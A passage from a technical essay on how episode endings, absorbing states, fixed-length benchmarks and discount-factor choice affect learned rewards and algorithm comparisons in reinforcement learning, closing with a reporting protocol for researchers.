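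The remedy is to learn the reward from data that include steps after termination, as Discriminator-Actor-Critic does. If the expert never falls, $D$ is low in the absorbing state. At $D = 0.01$, the formula $-\log(1-D)$ gives 0.01 per step and the AIRL formula gives −4.6. Over 800 steps, the totals are 8 and −3,676. An expert-like agent, with $D$ near 0.5, earns more under either formula, so falling is unattractive, but the information leak remains. Preference learning needs clips that continue into the absorbing state, like those in the delivery game.

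Continuing the physics simulation gives the network real observations of a robot on the ground, and an untrained agent produces many of them. Resetting creates a different artefact, a sudden jump in the robot's position, which the seals version of Hopper includes in the observation. After 200 steps of 0.008 seconds at 2 metres per second, the robot is 3.2 metres from the start, and the reset moves it back in a single step. A reward that calculates speed from those positions would give about −400 for that step, cancelling all the reward for moving forward during the run. The environment calculates its own reward before the reset, so that reward doesn't include the penalty. Researchers can avoid the discrepancy by excluding reset transitions when they apply a learned reward.

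Datasets recorded before an environment is changed keep their original episode lengths. Minari's *Simple*, a public dataset of a slowly hopping Hopper, has 999,206 steps in 1,952 episodes, or about 512 per episode. Padding every episode to 1,000 steps with an absorbing state would add about 950,000 artificial steps, nearly half of the resulting dataset. The recordings don't show what a fallen robot would have done next, so matching an environment that keeps simulating after a fall would require new simulations.

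### Suites with a fixed length

Some benchmarks were designed from the start without early termination of episodes. The best known is the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies with tasks such as balancing, reaching and walking. *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), which introduced it, presents a uniform reward structure as the basis for measuring performance across the suite.

In *dm_control* (2020), every task except LQR, a linear control problem, has rewards between 0 and 1 and no terminal states. The designers regard these as infinite-horizon tasks and approximate them with 1,000-step episodes. Rewards are close to 1 near the goal, and returns always fall between 0 and 1,000, so researchers can plot all these tasks on the same axis or average their returns. Equal episode lengths also prevent the survival bias that nonnegative rewards could otherwise create by favoring longer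 episodes.

The suite also handles bootstrapping. At each step, the environment returns a discount to apply to the value of what follows. This discount is 1 even on the last step, which indicates that the task could have continued.

Two papers can still use different horizons in this suite. *UniZero* (2024) keeps the 1,000-step episodes, but its agent makes 500 decisions in each, so one decision covers two steps. If the discount factor is 0.99 per decision, rewards 100 decisions ahead count for about 37% of their full value. Those 100 decisions span 200 simulation steps for this agent and 100 for an agent that decides on every step.

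A fixed-length suite isn't a drop-in replacement for the usual tasks, even when the task names match. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compared Hopper variants from different suites and found that the choice of variant can drastically change how well an algorithm appears to perform. The variants don't seem to be representative of each other. A reward function that outperforms others on the Control Suite's Hopper may therefore do worse than them on Gymnasium's for reasons unrelated to how episodes end.

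### What a fixed length costs

The most obvious drawback is wasted experience. According to the imitation documentation, ending episodes early speeds up training because it cuts out situations in which the agent's actions no longer matter. With an absorbing state, a beginner Hopper that falls after 20 steps plays 1,000 episodes in a million steps and gets only 20,000 steps of useful practice. With early endings or resets, nearly all the million steps are useful.

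Steps can also go to waste after an agent succeeds. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that in many episodes of two Control Suite tasks, Reacher and Finger Turn, the agent moves for about 100 steps and then does nothing for the remaining 900. The paper shortens the episodes to 500 steps, which still leaves the agent idle for about 80% of the time.

The idle steps also make scores look alike. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step at the target and nothing elsewhere. With a limit of 1,000 steps, an agent that arrives after 100 steps scores 900, and one that arrives after 150 scores 850. With a limit of 200, they score 100 and 50. The difference is 50 in both cases, but it is easy to overlook at the longer limit, especially after averaging over many tasks.

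Researchers who only want to compare finished episodes can avoid the waste. If an episode ended after $T$ steps and the limit is $H$, the return with an absorbing state that gives $r_a$ per step is

$$G_H = G_T + (H-T)\,r_a ,$$

without discounting. Nobody has to simulate the extra steps. Training is harder to shorten in this way, since Kostrikov and colleagues found that inserting such a lump sum made learning much less stable.

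Continuing the simulation past the original termination point can change the task. A fallen Hopper might learn to slide forward on its torso, and sliding at 1 metre per second for 800 steps would add 800 to its return. The best policy might also include getting up again. Neither skill was part of the original task, and the expert's recordings probably don't show either. A policy trained this way may look poor in the original environment, where the episode ends before it can start to get up.

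As with the walking robots, the agent needs to observe the time left if the task really ends after 1,000 steps. If the 1,000 steps only approximate an endless task, the algorithm should bootstrap at the limit. The imitation library doesn't support infinite horizons, so its users need to set a limit even for a task that has no end.

Each conversion has different drawbacks. For a learned reward on a walking robot, continuing the physics simulation after a fall seems the best default, provided that the bonus stops at the fall. The extra observations are real, and the designers' fall threshold no longer ends the episode. An absorbing state suits a maze or MountainCar, where nothing of interest follows success. Resetting makes sense when samples are hard to collect, but the evaluator then has to count falls separately.

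### Choosing the length

"Horizon" can mean two different numbers, which researchers can set separately. The episode limit determines how many rewards enter a score. The effective horizon is how far ahead the algorithm looks while learning, and the discount factor controls it.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined how far ahead an algorithm should look when it learns a reward from demonstrations. Let $\gamma_0$ be the true discount factor of the task and $\gamma$ the one used in learning. With $N$ demonstrated pairs of state and action, they bound the value lost by following the learned policy instead of the expert's. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

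$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} .$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $|S|$ is the number of states and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount factor $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ increases, more policies could be optimal, so a guess based on a small set of demonstrations is more likely to be wrong, and the square-root term grows. The other term is the error from being short-sighted, which disappears when $\gamma = \gamma_0$. The best $\gamma$ can therefore be lower than the true discount factor.

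The bound explains the direction of the effect but can't be used to estimate its size. At $\gamma = \gamma_0 = 0.99$, no policy can lose more than $100\,R_{\max}$. For a grid with 100 states, the bound drops below that limit only with more than 90,000 demonstrated pairs.

Xu and colleagues ran experiments on two kinds of grid task, each in an easier and a harder version, with a true discount factor of 0.99. They scored each learned policy by counting the states where its action differed from the expert's, so the score doesn't depend on episode length. For both algorithms they tested, the best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks and with every amount of data. With very few demonstrations, a fairly high value sometimes worked best, because it let the algorithm generalize from them to nearby states. In those cases, the best value fell sharply as data increased, and later rose again.

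To choose a discount factor without knowing the true reward, they held back 20% of the demonstrations. They learned a reward from the rest at each of 20 random discount factors, and kept the discount factor whose policy made the fewest mistakes on the held-back demonstrations. Policies chosen this way were nearly as good as those chosen with full knowledge of the expert's behaviour, and clearly better than those learned with a discount factor of 0.99.

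Every state in these grids can be reached from every other, so the experiments contain no absorbing states. Another of their results is still relevant to how episodes end. In their analysis, errors in the learned reward can arise only for actions that the expert didn't take, and a Hopper expert doesn't take the actions that lead to a fall. A shorter effective horizon limits the total error that results. If a learned reward is wrong by 0.5 on each of the 800 steps after a fall, the total error is 400 without discounting, about 50 at a discount factor of 0.99, and 5 at 0.9.

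Lowering the discount factor can also make the reward for reaching a distant goal negligible. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) argues that lowering it isn't feasible when the task is long and rewards are sparse. A reward of 1 that arrives after 500 steps is worth about 0.007 at the start if the discount factor is 0.99, and practically nothing if it is 0.9.

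A similar trade-off arises when language-model agents learn command-line tasks by imitation. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) bounds the error when the agent learns only from the first $H$ steps of a demonstration. A larger $H$ leaves less of the task unsupervised but adds estimation error, so increasing $H$ improves the bound only while the gain from extra supervision exceeds the added error. According to the paper, the length with the tightest bound need not work best in practice.

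When comparing reward functions, it is reasonable to base the episode limit on the task and the discount factor on held-back demonstrations. The limit should give a competent but slow policy time to finish, and it has to be the same for every reward function. The discount factor used in learning may differ between reward functions, as long as the final evaluation uses the same true reward, limit and discount factor for all of them.

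### A short reporting protocol

Much of the confusion in the earlier cases would have been easier to spot if papers had included the following details.

1. **Endings.** List every event that can end an episode and state whether the program treats it as a termination or a truncation. Give the time limit in both environment steps and agent decisions.
2. **Conversion.** Name the environment version and the settings. State what observation and reward follow an ending, and whether the learned reward also applies there.
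3. **Learning horizon.** Give the discount factor, how the researchers chose it, whether the algorithm bootstraps at the limit and whether the agent observes the time left.
4. **Lengths beside returns.** Report the average time before the first fall or success, and the number of resets if there are any. A return of 3,000 with four resets is a different result from 3,000 with none.
5. **Constant rewards.** Train the same agent, for the same number of steps, on +1 per step and on −1 per step, as suggested for the Atari games, and report both scores.
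6. **A second limit.** Repeat the comparison at half or double the length. If the order of the reward functions changes, report both orders.

Training on constant rewards also tests the conversion. If every episode has the same length and the constant applies on every step, the agent should learn nothing. In the seals Hopper, its true return should stay near the random policy's −60. If the agent learns to stay up anyway, training still treats falling and standing differently. For example, the program may give 0 instead of the constant after the fall, or add an entropy bonus that stops when the robot goes down.
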